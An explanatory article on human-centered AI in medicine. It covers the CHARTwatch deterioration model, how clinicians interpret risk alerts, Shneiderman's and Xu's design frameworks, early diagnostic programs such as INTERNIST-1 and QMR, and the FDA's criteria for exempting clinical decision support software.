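# Human-centered AI and clinicians' control over the interpretation of AI predictions

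## What is a clinical prediction pipeline, and where does interpretation enter it?

Human-centered AI (HCAI) is a design philosophy that aims for artificial intelligence to strengthen human abilities while people keep control and responsibility. It applies in hospitals whenever software estimates a patient's risk or suggests a diagnosis and a clinician has to decide what the output means. Such software is a form of clinical decision support, a broad category of programs that give clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, lists drug-interaction warnings and cancer-screening reminders alongside software that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events.

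A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that turns patient data into an estimated probability of a condition or event. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a disease now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether the patient will develop it. Some models are simple enough to calculate in one's head, and *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports that these remain the most popular in practice. Others use a hundred measurements and update every hour.

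The model is one part of a prediction pipeline, which runs from choosing the data and outcome, through training the model and displaying its predictions, to the clinical action and later monitoring. People make judgments throughout the pipeline, most of them before the clinician at the bedside sees a prediction.

### One hospital's model, from outcome to monitoring

In fall 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto switched on an early warning system named CHARTwatch in its general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and admits about 4,000 patients a year. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe how they built and ran it.

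The hospital first had to decide what to predict. Clinicians, administrators and data specialists considered sepsis, kidney injury and readmission before they settled on deterioration, meaning death in hospital or transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU). Unlike death, a transfer to the ICU is a doctor's decision, and it depends partly on which beds are available. For training, the developers widened the outcome to include moves to a four-bed step-up unit and to palliative care, so the model learned from a mixture of physical decline and staff decisions.

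Data scientists did most of the work of choosing the patients and preparing their data, as they usually do. They took the ward's complete admissions from April 2011 to December 2019 and left very short and very long stays out of the training set. The records contained impossible values, such as a body temperature of 6,932 °C, so the team cut off the most extreme 1% of values at each end. They averaged repeated measurements within six-hour windows. They filled in missing values with the patient's last measurement, or with the average if there was none. If nobody has repeated a patient's blood test, the prediction therefore uses an old result, and the final alert doesn't show this.

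Clinicians also rarely choose the method used to train the model. The developers tried several, including neural networks, and chose one that fits bent lines to the data to produce a score for each six-hour window. A simpler statistical model then combines the latest score with its change since admission and since the previous window. The chosen method performed about as well as the more complex ones and ran quickly. Choosing it also determined how much of the reasoning anyone could later follow, since no doctor can do this calculation at the bedside.

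Validation means checking the finished model on patients it did not learn from. Someone, generally a statistician or data scientist, must decide which measure of success counts. The most common is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. CHARTwatch scored 0.79 in a test period and 0.76 over its first 19 months of live use. Because AUC measures only ranking, it can stay high even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but surgeons who trusted the new numbers would leave women with cancer without the advanced surgery they need. The division would ruin the model's calibration, which is the agreement between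 predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. According to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, AUC dominates that field and researchers often ignore calibration.

The Toronto team also ran CHARTwatch silently for months, calculating scores for current patients without showing the scores to ward staff. During that time, the hospital changed its laboratory test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, and the developers had to rescale the new values. Testing on historical data would not have revealed this problem.

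The next part of the pipeline is the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which an alert fires or an action is advised. Van Calster and colleagues argue that medical considerations, not statistical ones, should determine it. Clinicians at St. Michael's asked for no more than two false alerts per true one, so at least a third of alerts should be correct. However, Pou-Prom and colleagues give the developers' target as 40%, while Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, give 30% for an earlier version. In live use, 26 or 27% of alerts were correct, depending on how the outcome is counted. That is nearly three false alerts per true one, more than the clinicians had wanted.

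Clinicians see only whether a patient's risk is high, medium or low, not the probability the model computed. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the team's phone receives a message that she "is high risk for transfer to ICU or death", with a link to the care protocol. The message does not list the findings that led to the score. Designers and clinicians chose this design together because they wanted something simple to act on. Charge nurses get the risk groups by email twice a day and use them to assign the sickest patients to more experienced nurses, and the palliative care team gets a daily list of patients newly at high risk.

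Doctors and nurses are responsible for the clinical action. An alert starts a pathway that includes measuring vital signs every four hours, and the developers advised staff to combine the prediction with their own judgment. A committee of physicians, nurses and data scientists met weekly at first, and later monthly, to review the alerts and the outcomes. In March 2022, after staff complained that a few patients were triggering many alerts, the team silenced every alert after a patient's fifth.

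Monitoring is difficult because a model's alerts can change the outcomes it predicts. If an alert brings a doctor in time and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient who came to no harm. A model retrained on such records could learn that similar patients are safe. Pou-Prom and colleagues call this an open research problem.

*CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), an announcement by the hospital's operator, Unity Health Toronto, reports a 26% fall in unanticipated deaths. The study behind the figure did not randomize patients. According to the scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the study compared the ward with its own past and with units that had no alerts, across 13,649 general-medicine and 8,470 comparison admissions. It also tested the alerts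 and the care pathway together, so any benefit can be attributed only to the pipeline as a whole.

### What a flag means

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients who come through a ward, and 2% of them have the condition it screens for. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the patients without the condition unflagged.

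| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No flag | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of 114 flagged patients, 16 have the condition, so a flag means about a 14% chance of disease (the positive predictive value). This is much lower than many people expect from a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because patients without the condition outnumber those with it 49 to 1, and the model wrongly flags a tenth of them. On a ward where 10% of patients had the condition, the same model would flag 80 true cases and 90 false ones, and a flag would mean a 47% chance. A clinician can't interpret a flag without knowing how common the condition is among her own patients.

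The doctor also has evidence of her own. If a bedside sign appears in half the patients with the condition and a tenth of those without it, about 8 true cases and 10 false ones among the flagged patients will show it. A flagged patient with the sign then has about a 45% chance of having the condition, and one without it about 8%. This calculation works only if the sign adds information beyond what the model has used. If the sign is low blood pressure and the model already uses blood pressure, a doctor who raises her estimate is counting the same evidence twice. To avoid this, she has to know what went into the score.

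Verma and colleagues measured something similar with real patients. Over four months in 2019, they asked doctors and nurses at St. Michael's which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care, and compared 3,374 answers with the predictions of an earlier CHARTwatch model that the staff could not see. When model and clinician both predicted high risk, 60% of the patients died or went to the ICU, compared with 35% when only the model did, 27% when only the clinician did, and 4% when neither did. Patients flagged by the model were therefore considerably more likely to die or go to the ICU if the clinician was also worried, and the same was true of patients the model did not flag. The 60% is a rough figure, since model and clinician agreed on high risk in only about 11 cases in a typical sample.

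Clinicians also have to interpret the absence of a flag. In live use, CHARTwatch had never classed as high risk more than four in ten of the patients who died or went to intensive care. It had classed nearly all of these missed patients as medium risk, a level that doesn't trigger a page.

Even a correct probability does not determine what the clinician should do. A 14% chance may justify another set of vital signs but be far too low to justify an operation. The clinician has to consider whether an input was wrong or missing, whether the team already knows about the danger and is treating it, and what the patient wants. Van Calster and colleagues observe that the harm of a missed case relative to a false alarm can vary with the patient's preferences and even between clinicians. A threshold fixed in advance for a whole ward cannot account for all of this.

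### When the output is prose

The software described so far produces a risk. A language model, software that has learned to write by training on large amounts of text, can instead write a diagnosis or a treatment plan. The FDA's examples include both kinds of software. One program estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, and another drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which a clinician should then review, revise and finalize.

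A predicted risk can be checked against outcomes, because about 14 in 100 of the patients given a risk of 14% should turn out to have the condition. It also leaves open what to do. A plan written in prose usually settles that question by naming a problem, omitting the alternatives and proposing an action. Such a plan often contains no probability, so there is nothing to calibrate and no threshold to debate. The clinician has to compare its statements with the chart one by one, which takes longer than reading a number and is easier to skip.

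Language models can also help with risk prediction without making the prediction themselves. Feng and colleagues used one to propose yes-or-no questions from clinical notes, such as whether a child lost consciousness after a head injury. The result was a five-question model for traumatic brain injury that clinicians could read in full and correct.

### Interpretive control

Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, divide a decision that a person and a machine reach together into modelling, exchanging and resolving, and argue that exchanging and resolving most need progress. The clinician takes part in those two. What she can do there depends on judgments others made earlier in the pipeline, and it is useful to have a working term for how much those judgments leave her to decide.

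Interpretive control is a clinician's real ability to examine an AI output, weigh it against other evidence, and decide what it means for the patient. It has three parts:

- access to the basis of the output
- freedom and time to weigh it against other evidence
- power to decide otherwise

The parts of interpretive control draw on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she knows enough about the situation, controls her own attention and actions, has the power to change what happens, and has fitting intentions. Interpretive control leaves out intentions because it describes what a clinician's situation allows her to do, and designers have limited influence over what she wants. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also acknowledges this limit, but suggests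 that satisfying work encourages good intentions.

Regulators have written similar demands into their rules. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review, and because haste worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. A deterioration alert meant to speed up care would probably fail it too. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. According to the law firm CMS, the high-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028.

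Signing off is different, because a doctor signs off when her name goes on the record next to the output, whether or not she could have reached another conclusion. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. A hospital would create one if it let doctors click "disagree" but sent every patient down the same pathway anyway. Taking away the choice may also affect how people see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash than participants who had one. These are feelings about a simulated task outside medicine, but they suggest that power and knowledge are hard to separate in practice.

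By this measure, clinicians using CHARTwatch are in a mixed position. They are trained in what the risk groups mean, but the alert shows none of the findings behind it. Time is less of a problem than on many wards, with a median of two alerts a day among about 84 patients. Staff also have some freedom to depart from the pathway. Even after more than a year, they measured vital signs as often as it prescribes after only about 74% of alerts. However, that figure doesn't distinguish doctors who examined the patient and decided against more frequent checks from those who never got to the bedside.

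## What does human-centered AI ask of designers?

Most of what the staff at St. Michael's could do with a CHARTwatch alert depended on choices its designers had already made. Human-centered AI is mainly a body of advice to designers, and it grew out of an older movement in computing. Wei Xu (2026) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that in the 1980s the industry built computers mainly for experts and often neglected other users' needs. The psychologist Donald Norman and others responded with human-centered design, in which designers study the people who will use a system, let them try an early version, and then revise it.

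Xu, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), applied this approach to AI in 2019. He drew technology, human factors and ethics as a triangle and argued that a project has to handle all three together. For example, a hospital's model may rank patients well and treat groups of patients fairly, but still fail because nurses can't tell what its message means. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published a framework in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and expanded it in a 2022 book of the same title. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society notes in its *Book Review* (2022) that researchers with roots in aviation psychology had been making many of his points for 40 years.

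### Control and automation as separate measures

Shneiderman was arguing against a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4, it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards, with less and less reporting until, at level 10, it acts without any human involvement. A CHARTwatch page, which links to a single care protocol, would be near level 4. A system that ordered a blood test unless a doctor canceled it within ten minutes would be at level 6.

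On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman thinks the trade-off is often unnecessary, and he notes that Sheridan himself was surprised in 2000 by how seriously people had taken the levels. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, yet the photographer sees the picture before taking it and can touch a different point to focus on. It is highly automated and the user is in control. Shneiderman therefore draws a chart with computer automation on one axis and human control on the other. He illustrates its four corners with ways of giving patients pain medication:

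| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. The pump blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over a few hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease. Hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control center. |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | A machine chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

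The top right is usually the goal. The sensors in the bottom-right design can't measure how much pain the patient feels, which is a good reason to give her a trigger. Similarly, the doctors and nurses whom Verma and colleagues questioned had worries about patients that added information to the model's prediction.

Shneiderman places pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and airbags in the bottom right of his chart rather than the top right. He accepts low human control for these devices because nobody has time to intervene, but he requires extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses the same chart but treats the whole bottom-right corner as a problem, on the grounds that such systems blur responsibility and encourage people to defer to the machine. Taken literally, this would rule out pacemakers, so Shneiderman's version is more useful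 for medicine.

He also marks two danger zones at the edges of the chart, excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that the software could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. A design with excessive human control leaves people free to make fatal mistakes. The remedy is an interlock, a mechanism such as the pain pump's lockout period that blocks a dangerous action. A hospital would have excessive automation if it let a model reorder the queue of waiting patients without telling the nurses, and excessive human control if it let any one doctor switch off the alerts for a whole ward.

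An ordinary risk model is harder to place on the chart. Shneiderman writes that in medical care there may be time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or probe further, but he lists intensive care units with aircraft and pacemakers among the life-critical uses. A deterioration alert concerns patients who may be on their way from general medical care to intensive care. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers still have to develop objective measures of control and automation. Without them, two people who disagree about a system's place on the chart have no way to settle it.

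### Xu's principles as requirements on a risk model

Xu sets out nine general guiding principles. He does not apply them to hospital risk models, so the requirements below illustrate what they could mean for such models.

Human augmentation means that AI should strengthen people's abilities and not replace their judgment. The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" for the same idea. Xu expects AI to make up for human limits in memory, attention and data processing, while people contribute judgment, empathy and ethical reasoning. A model's AUC measures how well the model performs alone, so it can't show whether clinicians do better with it. The requirement would have to be that clinicians who use the model recognize a larger share of deteriorating patients than similar clinicians without it, and do so without many more false alarms.

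In human-led collaboration, people set the goals, make the final decisions and step in when necessary, while the AI contributes speed and pattern recognition. A risk model's alert should therefore never start a treatment by itself. A clinician's correction must also reach everyone who received the prediction. If a doctor at St. Michael's examines a patient and concludes that the alert was wrong, the charge nurses and palliative care staff who also received the prediction need to see her conclusion. Otherwise, they will keep acting on the score despite her decision.

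Under the principle of accountability and responsibility, people are to blame for bad outcomes, never the software. Xu wants developers to document their choices and keep records of decisions, and he divides responsibility among developers, hospitals and regulators. Shneiderman recommends audit trails modeled on aircraft flight recorders, internal reviews of near misses and independent oversight. A hospital could log every alert, including the model's version, the data it used, the threshold, who received the alert and what they did. It could also name a person responsible for each earlier choice, such as which outcome the model predicts or when to silence repeated alerts. Otherwise, the doctor at the bedside is likely to be blamed for a threshold she did not set.

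The other six principles could become requirements like these:

| Principle | Possible requirement on a risk model |
|---|---|
| Human controllability | A clinician can dismiss an alert without anyone's approval, and the ward has a working routine for days when the model is off. |
| Transparency and explainability | The alert shows the main findings behind the score and the age of each test result. |
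| Ethical alignment | Developers report missed cases and false alarms separately for different groups of patients. |
| User experience | Nurses try the alert during real shifts before launch, and its wording changes if they misread it. |
| Safety and reliability | Staff get a warning when data stop arriving or the laboratory changes a test. |
| Sustainability | The hospital pays for monitoring and retraining for as long as the model runs. |

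Some of these principles conflict. An alert that lists every finding is more transparent but takes longer to read, and the staff at St. Michael's had wanted something simple to act on. Xu acknowledges that such conflicts are common and says designers must balance the principles case by case.

### Tool or teammate?

Designers also disagree about what kind of thing they are designing. The dispute goes back to 1960, when the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people should think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills supplement their own. Even this early "colleague" was a subordinate because, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), Licklider wanted people to set the goals and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work.

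In a second paper from 2020, Shneiderman asks designers to give up the language and imagery of autonomous teammates and to think instead of powerful appliances and remotely operated devices. His book, as HFES describes it, extends the point to four pairs of metaphors. He prefers "supertools" to intelligent agents, remote-controlled "tele-bots" to teammates, control centers to autonomous systems, and household-style appliances to social robots. One of his reasons is that computers differ from people, so designers gain more by using the computer's own strengths, such as sensors and large displays of information, than by imitating people. Another is that responsibility stays clear when everyone regards the machine as equipment.

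In an essay, Shneiderman (2021) went further and told readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence, creativity and responsibility. AI has since outperformed people at many intellectual tasks, so the claim about intelligence is now hard to defend. The claim about responsibility still holds because it doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. A hospital can question, retrain or dismiss a doctor, but none of this makes sense for a program. Arguments for human control that rest on AI's weaknesses become less convincing as models improve, so designers would do better to base them on responsibility.

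In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, writes that he thinks the word "partner" leads people to treat AI as human, when all that matters is its answers. Defenders of the teammate idea reply that a teammate need not resemble a person. Their favorite example, according to a forum post by HFES's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, is the search-and-rescue dog. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks teammates must have human minds, but it gives no reason to share authority with the machine, since the dog's handler still directs the search.

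In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) calls Shneiderman's worry about losing control valid but accepts collaboration with AI as long as people lead and make the final decision. He also concedes that AI is not yet an effective collaborator.

For a risk model, both positions leave the decision to the clinician, but they differ over what the software may do before she decides. Xu describes a two-way collaboration in which the person follows what the AI is doing and the AI monitors the person's behavior, intentions and emotional state. On a ward, such a system might detect that a nurse was overloaded and hold back the less urgent alerts. With Shneiderman's kind of tool, the hospital would decide in advance when to hold back alerts, and the nurse could look up the rule. In the collaborative version, she may not know which alerts she is missing, and her final authority covers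 only the ones she receives. Xu's condition is therefore too weak unless it also covers what the software withholds.

Evidence for the teammate idea lags behind its popularity. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how the roles given to AI affect people's acceptance of it, makes this point about the word "teammate". In *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on decision support, including in healthcare, and described a "fluency trap", in which smooth interaction raises users' trust without improving their decisions. This is a particular danger with language models, which write as a colleague would. Specialists have not settled the question in the title of *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a collection of essays.

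### Can a design fail the test?

Critics complain that "human-centered" is so vague that any product can qualify, and they have plenty of support in the literature. Capel and Brereton (2023) reviewed the research that uses the term, more than 250 studies by Xu's account, and found considerable ambiguity about how to design or evaluate human-centered AI. The studies ranged from mathematical models of human behavior to projects that users helped design.

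Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, collected 81 definitions and extracted 78 attributes from them. He reduced these to 26 with the help of 15 experts, then asked 120 practitioners to rate each from 1 to 7. Human values came first with an average of 5.91. Human control, which is central for both Shneiderman and Xu, averaged 5.38, and its ratings varied more than those of any other attribute in the top half of the ranking. The exact order means little, since with 120 people, chance could explain the small differences between neighboring averages. But the variation in the ratings of human control suggests that people who work on AI disagree about how much control human-centeredness requires.

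Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, makes the more basic objection that the label distinguishes nothing. In Guest's view, all AI is human-centered because it takes over some part of human thinking and relies on people to make it work. Guest would ask instead whether a technology enhances people's thinking, replaces it harmlessly, or displaces it so that they lose the skill. The answer can depend on the user, since a calculator does no harm to an adult who knows arithmetic but can keep a child from learning to add. By the same reasoning, a risk model might help an experienced doctor but hold back a trainee, so designers couldn't tell its effect from the model's properties alone.

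Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, concede that many guidelines are too abstract for practice. They propose a hierarchy that leads from broad goals through principles and guidelines to measurable requirements for a product. Starting from human controllability, for example, a team could write the guideline that clinicians must be able to set an alert aside quickly. It could then turn the guideline into a test that a product can fail, such as requiring that 19 out of 20 nurses in a trial dismiss an alert and record a reason within 15 seconds.

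The reply is partly right. St. Michael's limit on false alerts was a requirement of this kind, and the live system did not meet it. But one principle can lead to many requirements, and a company that writes its own can choose those it already meets. The 15-second test would not measure whether nurses dismiss the right alerts. Xu and colleagues demonstrated their method on cars that share control with a driver, so how well it works in a hospital is still unknown.

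### When there is no time

Another objection is that high automation and high control are compatible only when people have time. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to check an alert against the chart. With two alerts a day, as at St. Michael's, she can check them all. With 20 an hour, checking would take the whole hour, and she would have to accept or ignore some alerts unread. She has the same buttons in both cases, but much less control in the second, because the added automation has used up the time she needs to check the alerts.

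Shneiderman answers with the example of the pacemaker. When a device must act immediately, designers should accept low human control and compensate with testing and monitoring. This is sensible, but it means that the old trade-off between automation and human control still holds in some of the most dangerous situations. The approach also suits a pacemaker better than a sepsis alert. Shneiderman reserves full automation for well-understood, predictable tasks, but caring for a patient who may have sepsis is often both urgent and poorly understood. The FDA's doubts about software for urgent decisions point to the same problem.

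Part of the conflict disappears once designers specify what people should control. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. CHARTwatch automates the first two almost completely and leaves the others to staff, so it can be highly automated without making decisions for them. People can also exercise control ahead of time. With the pain pump in the top-right quadrant, the patient decides when to ask for relief, software chooses the dose, and preset limits prevent an overdose. A hospital could likewise let an urgent alert summon a nurse automatically, under rules its clinicians had agreed on in calmer conditions, and leave the treatment to the doctor who arrives. The doctor would still have little time to judge the patient, however the stages were divided.

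### Which human?

The patient holds the trigger of Shneiderman's pain pump, but the user of a risk model is a doctor or nurse working from the patient's data. A designer who studies users, as human-centered design recommends, will therefore study clinicians, and may produce something that suits them better than it serves patients.

Clinicians' and patients' interests differ. Fewer false alerts make a nurse's shift easier, but a patient might accept five unnecessary checks for one that catches her decline. St. Michael's introduced its rule silencing repeated alerts in response to staff complaints. Designers can't tell from staff satisfaction whether the rule also helped patients, by keeping attention on new cases, or hid a real change in someone who had already triggered several alerts.

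*Problematizing "Empowerment" in HCAI* (2023) argues that writers on HCAI assume people have already given up the choice to refuse, then present empowerment as something granted to those people from above. This argument about consent concerns users in general, but it applies with more force to patients. A clinician can at least override a score. If a ward runs its model on everyone, a patient cannot decline unless the hospital provides a way, and she may never learn that she has a score.

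Defenders can point out that the principles also cover people other than the user. Under ethical alignment, Xu calls for involving everyone a system affects and giving people control over their own data. He also wants designers to consider organizations and society as well as the user. A hospital could therefore give patients seats on the committee that sets the threshold. The committee would still have to decide how many extra checks by busy nurses are worth making to rescue one patient earlier. None of the nine principles ranks the patient's interest above the clinician's.

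## What separates an aid to judgment from a substitute for it?

Medical AI researchers have been concerned with the difference between advising a physician and deciding for her since the field began. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, describe a call in the early 1970s for computers to augment doctors' reasoning. The first expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from specialists and textbooks to a single case, appeared in the same years.

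One of the most ambitious diagnostic programs came from the University of Pittsburgh. Jack Myers, a physician known for his skill at diagnosis, built it with the computer scientist Harry Pople and a medical student, Randolph Miller. Their paper, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describes an attempt to cover all of internal medicine instead of one small part of it.

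*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how the team behind the program used published studies to compile a profile of about 85 findings for each disease. They gave each finding a score from 0 to 5 for how strongly it pointed to the disease and a score from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. These scores roughly correspond to positive predictive value and sensitivity. In alcoholic hepatitis, for example, jaundice scored 1 on the first scale because other diseases cause it far more often, and 3 on the second because roughly half the patients have it. The program's vocabulary grew to about 5,000 findings. A physician usually spent 60 to 90 minutes translating her patient's case into this vocabulary, typing it in and watching the program work toward a diagnosis.

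Miller and a later colleague, Fred Masarie, came to reject this arrangement, in which the physician supplies data and receives a verdict. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argue that doctors were reluctant to adopt diagnostic programs partly because developers had an overambitious idea of the programs' role. Miller adds in a later history that physicians are rarely helpless when a case is hard. INTERNIST-1 also could not take in some of what they knew, such as the order in which symptoms appeared. It therefore received nearly the same description of appendicitis, which develops within hours, as of Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation that can cause similar pain and fever over a long period.

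Their alternative, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles but let the physician decide what to ask. At its simplest, it was an electronic textbook that could, for example, list the diseases most easily confused with gout. It could also rank possible diagnoses from a few findings. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anemia, it listed 135, with an infection of the heart valves first. A physician could also enter her own diagnosis for critique. QMR then listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the questions or tests that would best help confirm it. Each request took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

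The 1990 article is a two-page reflection by two developers on their own project. INTERNIST-1 also had other handicaps, since consultations were long and users needed an account on a grant-funded computer at Stanford. Doctors may have stayed away because the program was slow and hard to reach, regardless of whether they objected to being given verdicts. A language model can now read a chart and suggest a diagnosis in seconds, so inconvenience no longer discourages doctors from asking for a verdict. The point about wasted knowledge still holds, because the physician has evidence that the program lacks and can use it only if she takes part in the reasoning.

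A program designed to aid clinicians' judgment can still act as a substitute for it. Miller and his colleagues designed INTERNIST-1 "to aid the physician", but it became their example of an oracle.

### Four tests that can disagree

A better test would be based on what happens between the AI's output and the patient's care. At least four criteria are possible: whether the clinician forms the judgment, carries out the action, can check the basis of the output, and would notice an error.

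The most natural test is who forms the judgment, but this is hard to observe because it happens in someone's head. One clue is whether the physician reaches a diagnosis before seeing the program's. A physician who uses QMR to critique her diagnosis must already have one, whereas a physician who consulted INTERNIST-1 could wait for the program's.

It is much easier to establish who carried out an action than who made the judgment behind it, because hospital computers record who placed each order. But knowing who acted is less informative. A doctor who signs every order that software drafts for her carries out all the actions but may make none of the judgments. Conversely, if doctors write a rule that patients starting a certain drug need a potassium test after three days, and software places the orders, the doctors have made the judgment in advance and the software only carries it out.

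Being able to check the basis of an output is different from noticing that the output is wrong. Feng and colleagues' five-question model for head injuries is simple enough for a clinician to read in full. But if a note wrongly records that a child stayed conscious, the clinician can check every step of the calculation and still accept a false result. A CHARTwatch page gives no basis, yet a nurse who finds the flagged patient comfortable, with normal vital signs, has a reason to doubt it.

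| Tool | Does the clinician form the judgment? | Does she carry out the action? | Can she check the basis? | Would she notice an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 consultation | No | Yes | In principle, from the disease profiles | Perhaps, if she already suspected another disease |
| QMR's critique of her diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, because she has her own view to compare |
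| CHARTwatch page | In part: the model judges the risk, and she judges the patient | Yes | No | A false alarm, often; a missed patient, rarely, since no page arrives |
| Automatic potassium test under a rule doctors wrote | Yes, in advance | No | Yes | Only if someone reviews the orders |
| Treatment plan drafted by a language model | Only if she thinks the case through herself | Yes | Yes, line by line against the chart | A wrong statement, perhaps; a missing option, less likely |

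The last column contains guesses. Only experiments that include wrong outputs can show whether clinicians catch them. A designer can answer the questions about execution and access before anyone uses the tool. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on robots and AI in clinical care, recommends reporting several dimensions of autonomy separately, because a single label can hide the differences between them.

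If a single test has to separate an aid from a substitute, it should be whether the clinician or the AI forms the judgment. The best evidence is whether clinicians notice the AI's errors, since a doctor who has formed her own view can compare it with the AI's output.

### The legal line in the United States

US law has to draw a line for every product because the answer determines who checks it. A company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before it can sell a medical device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted decision support software that meets all of four criteria:

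1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

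Exempt software can reach a hospital without the regulator's review. The clinician checks it instead, so the requirement of independent review matters most here.

The FDA's reading of the criteria has changed. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, accused the agency of adding conditions not in the statute. The FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29 with a corrected one that deletes a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance is not binding, so developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

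To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. Developers should explain in plain language how the method works, what data they built it on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value. The FDA wants the most useful information to come first, to avoid overload. It expects adequate background information even when the software is proprietary.

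Two of the FDA's examples show how it applies the exemption from device regulation. One program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in treatment guidelines and whether any expected data are missing, so it qualifies. The other, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its users have enough time and training to review the suggestions, but the FDA treats it as a device because it does not adequately show which information it took from the record or which variables mattered most.

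The FDA's test is whether clinicians have access to the basis of a recommendation. Much of this information can be in the labeling (the documents that come with the product), and a clinician who never opens it has the same access as one who studies it. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but its recommendations for independent review do not include providing evidence that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

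The FDA's interpretation of "recommendation" is closer to Miller and Masarie's complaint. The agency considers software to support a clinician if it offers a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not if it issues one specific diagnosis or directive. However, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and one that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as referral to a spine specialist.

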